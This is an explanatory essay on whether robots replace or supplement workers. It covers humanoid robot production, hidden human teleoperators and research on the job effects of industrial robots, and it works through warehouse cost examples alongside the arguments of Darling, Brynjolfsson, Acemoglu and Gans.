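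The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots won't learn to use their hands from videos of people, because human dexterity depends on touch, which videos don't record. He also warns that full-size walking robots are dangerous to stand near, since they can fall and need a lot of energy to stay upright.

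Even if Darling and Brooks are right and humanoid robots fail, that would mainly protect workers whose jobs are too varied for a specialized machine. Robots can take over human tasks without having a human shape, as Unimate did in 1961.

### How many humanoids there are

Tesla has by far the most ambitious plans. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that the company was building several hundred Optimus humanoids a week in September 2026. Lambert also describes a report that the robots' hands break, suppliers can't keep up and the AI can't generalize. Rivière and Denain call this last problem transfer.

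In October Musk announced early production on a line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million robots a year. Palihapitiya calculates that at full speed the line would take under three days to match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids, which implies sales of fewer than about 8,200 that year. But *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that Tesla called the Fremont operation an "Early Ramp" and set no production target. Musk said that shipments to customers could begin in 2027, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). Tesla is also building a factory in Texas with a long-term planned capacity of 10 million robots a year, but workers there were still pouring concrete in September (Zhou, 2026, *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*).

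In 2024, Agility Robotics' humanoid robot, Digit, began moving plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia for the logistics company GXO. Agility started on a smaller scale than Amazon, which has more than a million robots in its facilities, most of them with little autonomy.

Plans for humanoids deserve some skepticism, because people have predicted general-purpose robots for decades. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Even so, Bhamidipaty and colleagues think the evidence for such robots is growing.

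### The people behind the robots

Many robots depend on people whom customers and visitors don't see. Vulcan requests help from a person when it can't handle an item. Stretch unloads a container by itself, but an employee has to bring the robot to the right place first. At a Tesla event in 2024, remote operators helped the Optimus robots that mingled with the guests. The company 1X, which began taking orders for its household humanoid Neo in 2025, offered to have its staff steer the robot through chores it hadn't learned.

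Robots learn from data that people produce by guiding a robot's arms through a task or recording themselves doing it. Engineers then train a model on this data. The company Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks in a challenge called the Robot Olympics, which included unlocking a door with a key. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. The method therefore needs little human work to get a robot to demonstrate a task, but probably much more to make it reliable.

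These jobs support Darling's view that robots still need people, but the jobs may not last. A robot that one operator steers all day moves the work to a different place without reducing it. If the robot improves until one operator can look after ten, as in the mines, the company needs far fewer operators. The company has a reason to aim for this, because supervision is one of the costs that make robots more expensive than people.

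## Labor economics and the choice to replace workers

How many people a company keeps alongside its robots depends on how much each person can now get done and how much more the company sells. Economists study both with models that divide work into tasks. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) describes an economy in which each industry makes its product by completing a range of tasks in fixed proportions. Robots can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the rest.

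In this model, robots can both reduce and increase the demand for labor. Demand falls when machines take over tasks that workers did (the displacement effect). It rises when cheaper production leads other tasks and industries to need more people (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, give the example of fiber-optic cables, which electricians had to learn to plan, install and maintain. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

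### A warehouse with carrying robots

Suppose a warehouse ships 1,000 orders a day with 100 workers, who each handle ten orders and spend half the day carrying things. The company then buys robots that do all the carrying, so each worker can handle 20 orders. The warehouse now needs only 50 workers to ship 1,000 orders a day. It needs 100 again if orders rise to 2,000, and it hires more workers only if orders rise above that.

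The robots help every worker who stays, but the warehouse needs fewer people unless orders double. That would be true even if the robots lifted loads that no person could, which would make them supplements in Darling's sense.

Orders are unlikely to double. Say each worker costs $200 a day and customers pay an average of $200 per order, so labor accounts for $20 of the price. If the robots cost $2,000 a day, the cost of handling an order falls to $12, and the company can cut its price by 4%. Few products would sell twice as much after a 4% price cut. One warehouse might double its orders by taking them from a competitor, but then the competitor needs fewer workers. Customers will also spend the money they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere, though not necessarily in the same town or for people with the same skills.

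Now suppose the robots cost $9,800 a day. They still replace 50 workers, who cost $10,000, but the company saves only 20 cents an order. Customers hardly notice, and almost nothing offsets the lost jobs. Economists use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are good enough to displace workers but not good enough to raise productivity much. Such machines can therefore be worse for workers than excellent ones.

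The warehouse might also hire technicians to look after the robots. That would be new work, but new work doesn't always pay well. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Most people could learn the work quickly, so the pay was low, and automation now threatens many of those jobs.

Extra demand helps workers only if there are still tasks for people to do. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, and that job later disappeared completely. Other jobs include tasks that outsiders overlook. In *Humans and Robots*, Darling recalls a chauffeur whose year of training included first aid and protecting passengers from attack. He asked her whether a robot car could do CPR. It couldn't, but that protects his job only if enough passengers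 will pay for a driver who can.

### Industrial robots in the United States and Europe

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the overall effect of industrial robots on American workers between 1990 and 2007. They divided the country into commuting zones, which are local labor markets, and calculated each zone's exposure to robots. For each of 19 industries, they multiplied the national growth in robots per worker by the industry's earlier share of employment in the zone, then added up the results. An industry that employed a fifth of a zone's workers and added ten robots per thousand workers nationally would add two robots per thousand workers to that zone's exposure.

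An industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, and that trouble could be the cause of the job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in other rich countries to isolate the part of American adoption that came from better robots. This wouldn't remove the effect of a shock that hit the same industries in both Europe and the United States. But the exposed zones had not followed a different trend from other zones between 1970 and 1990, and the results held up when the researchers accounted for imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and the loss of routine jobs to software.

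American companies added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In a commuting zone with average exposure to robots, this lowered the employed share of the population by 0.37 percentage points and wages by 0.73%, compared with a zone that had no exposure. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs. The national loss was smaller because cheaper products helped other zones. In the published version of this research, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment share by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Robohub's *how many jobs do robots really replace* equates this to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, and MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs.

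A loss of 400,000 jobs is small in a country with well over 100 million workers, and Acemoglu has said that people can overstate the impact. But the losses fell mainly on manufacturing, on blue-collar and assembly workers, and on people without a college degree. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no occupation or level of education in which employment rose to make up for them.

Graetz and Michaels (2015), in *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?*, were more optimistic. They compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots raised productivity and wages. The published version, *Robots at work* (2018), estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth and lowered prices. It reports no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment shrank.

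Both results could be right. Graetz and Michaels compared industries across countries, while Acemoglu and Restrepo compared places within one country, and a finding of no significant loss does not rule out a modest one. The studies differ in too many other ways to credit better policy in Europe for the difference in results, though that explanation would fit Darling's premise about choice. In both studies, less-skilled workers did worst.

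In 2026, Acemoglu and Restrepo examined which tasks companies automate. As Acemoglu and colleagues describe it, companies target tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere, which lowers workers' earnings. A company can profit from such automation even if it makes production less efficient, as long as the owners' share grows by more than the total shrinks.

The robots in the two earlier studies were mostly reprogrammable machines that welded, painted, assembled or packaged things without an operator. The car industry used 39% of them. Like Unimate, they displaced workers but didn't look human.

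### Darling on companies and policy

In her 2020 essay, Darling calls eliminating workers to cut costs "a choice", and a short-sighted one. Robots don't make such decisions, she writes, so blaming them obscures the people who do. She wants companies to ask how technology could help their employees do a better job, and she expects larger gains in the long run from robots that make people more productive or their work less repetitive.

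The warehouse shows a difficulty with Darling's advice. Its robots do what she recommends by doubling each worker's productivity and removing the dullest half of the job, but 50 people may still be out of work.

She also worries about workers who keep their jobs. In a passage from *The New Breed* quoted by Times Higher Education, Darling warns that robots "can change jobs in ways that are invisible" and add unintended burdens. In the warehouse, walking between shelves may have been the workers' only rest, and now each of them packs twice as many orders. At a talk in Barcelona in March 2026, reported in Nextgov's *Robotics ethicist calls for stronger US guardrails as automation accelerates*, Darling also cited the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to a machine takes the blame for failures that managers or designers set in motion.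 Her example was a fatal crash in Arizona involving an Uber self-driving car, where the safety driver took much of the blame and the organization's failures got less attention.

Much of Darling's Barcelona talk was about policy. She said that companies "are rewarded for profit" and for being first to market, not for decisions that support people. Their ethics boards haven't changed this, because companies follow the boards' advice only when it doesn't conflict with profit. She would rather put social scientists on engineering teams from the start, as the Toyota Research Institute does. She said that the United States does too little to retrain or support displaced workers "for the transformation that's coming", and told the audience to vote for politicians who care about workers. Duke Sanford reports that in her lecture at Duke, she also called the choice between helping and replacing workers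 as much political as technical.

Darling's emphasis has moved from exaggerated fear toward weak policy, but she hasn't reversed her position. In the 2021 introduction to *The New Breed*, she wrote of "an exaggerated fear of losing human work", but she also listed "nonlinear economic disruption" among the real problems ahead and complained that false determinism hides people's choices about the systems around technology. The 2020 essay also mentions corporate incentives.

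The change in emphasis still matters because it affects who has to act. A good book might persuade companies to stop replacing workers if they do it out of short-sightedness. But if they do it because it is profitable, they may already understand their situation, and someone else has to change the incentives. Darling's remarks in Barcelona fit the second explanation, which is also closer to what many economists think.

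### Economists who want to steer technology

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, shares Darling's complaint that people judge machines by comparing them with humans. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson prefers augmentation, which lets people do things they couldn't before, to automation, which copies what they already do. He asks readers to imagine that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pots and carts, but nothing like modern medicine or living standards. Darling similarly asks why anyone would recreate abilities people already have.

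Brynjolfsson also argues that workers lose bargaining power when machines replace them. Workers whom a company can't do without can insist on a share of what it earns. If they are replaced, a government could in principle still support them generously, but their income would depend on decisions by the people who control the technology, and they would have little leverage if those people changed their minds. Brynjolfsson's "trap" is being stuck in that position. The risk of this is a reason to prefer machines that supplement workers, even if society could afford to pay everyone who lost a job.

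He also explains why companies lean toward automation. Swapping a machine into an existing task is simpler than reorganizing a business, and the savings are easy to measure. American taxes also favor automation. If two companies each make $1 billion in profit, and one employs a thousand people while the other employs nobody, only the first generates payroll taxes and taxes on wages. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. A company that trains its workers may also lose them to a competitor, so it gets only part of the benefit of the training.

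But automation and augmentation are hard to tell apart in practice. Brynjolfsson rightly says that a worker with a bulldozer is worth far more to an employer than one with a shovel, but the bulldozer also leaves less work for people with shovels. His other example is the jet engine, which let each pilot carry many more passengers. Airlines still employed more pilots because demand for flights grew even faster. The warehouse workers were in the same position after orders more than doubled.

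Acemoglu and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. A tool that makes people faster at their existing tasks may not qualify, since higher output can push down prices and wages. Only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. The carrying robots would count as automation, even if the remaining workers liked them.

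Acemoglu and colleagues' cases include one Darling also used, AI search at the US patent office. Almost 80% of examiners had used it by June 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call it pro-worker, because examiners can spend more time on judgment and might make comparisons that were impossible before. But they say it may simply save labor if it only lets examiners do the same work faster. A clearer success comes from China, where delivery workers with impaired hearing struggled to phone customers. After a delivery platform added a chatbot that converted between speech and text, these workers closed the gap in customer reviews. The chatbot supplied an ability they lacked and left the rest of the job to them, which is very close to what Darling means by a supplement.

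The employer's intentions matter as well as the technology. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides low-paid cleaners through their tasks with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technically similar, but one is meant to build workers' independence and the other apparently to control them. They can't predict which model will prevail, and acknowledge that employers might find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance.

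They propose nine policies for the United States. One would tax labor and equipment more equally. Another would use the government's buying power in health care, where public insurance pays 43% of the bill, and in education. Others would give workers more say over AI and more control over the use of their expertise to train it. The case for these policies depends on the assumption that the market produces too little pro-worker AI, and they admit that the evidence for this is anecdotal and that there are no authoritative estimates.

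The economist Joshua Gans isn't convinced. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads it will tend to make it cheaper. By that standard, education would be suspect, since teaching everyone to read reduced the advantage of those who already could. He also thinks the effects of a technology are too hard to predict for governments to pick the good ones, and that most of the nine policies don't correct any identified market failure. The last objection seems too strong for the tax proposal, which targets a specific bias, but it works better against general calls for more expertise or competition.

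### When automation opens up work

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, go further and argue that copying a human skill can be good for most workers. London taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Phone maps then made that skill available to everyone, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the maps also supplemented other people's skills, because anyone with a car and a phone could now do similar work through Uber.

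Their model has a task that needs a rare skill and a task that anyone can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled worker does an hour of each, makes one unit and earns up to 1. Everyone else earns 0.8 for two hours of other work. A machine then takes over the skilled task, so any worker can spend both hours on the easy one. Splitting the job wastes 30% of the output, leaving 1.4 units per worker, and the machine costs 0.35 per unit, or 0.49 per worker. If employers compete for workers, each worker can earn the remaining 0.91. Skilled workers lose at most 0.09 and the others gain 0.11, so with two unskilled workers for every skilled one, workers as a group gain. If everyone had the rare skill, nobody would gain, and employers could push wages down just by threatening to buy the machine.

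The calculation holds the product's price fixed, but output per skilled worker in the economy rises from 1 unit to 4.2. Customers would therefore have to buy more than four times as much at the same price. As in the warehouse, the result depends heavily on demand.

American figures for taxi drivers and chauffeurs fit both sides of the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that their number grew from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. Automating navigation opened the job to many more people, at lower relative pay, and left them with driving as their main task, which self-driving cars can now take over.

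### How much choice one company has

Darling's premise is that people choose whether robots replace workers, but competition may leave a single company with little choice. In the warehouse, a competitor with $2,000 robots can charge $8 less per order than a company that keeps all 100 workers. A manager who refuses on principle to replace workers may lose the customers, and then the workers' jobs. Darling's remark that companies earn rewards for being first to market supports this point.

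This objection is weaker when robots are only slightly cheaper than people. A company that keeps its workers instead of using the $9,800 robots gives up only 20 cents an order, which it could plausibly recover through better service or lower staff turnover. Companies with little competition have even more freedom to keep people, but they can also afford wasteful automation that weakens workers' bargaining position.

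Governments can change the calculation for every company at once, though this works better in some cases than in others. If a tax cut made each worker $5 a day cheaper, keeping all 100 would cost $19,500, slightly less than the $19,550 for 50 workers and the more expensive robots. But keeping everyone would still cost more than using the $2,000 robots, which would bring the total down to $11,750. In that case, the 50 replaced workers would need the retraining and support that Darling asked for in Barcelona, and the savings from the robots could help pay for it.
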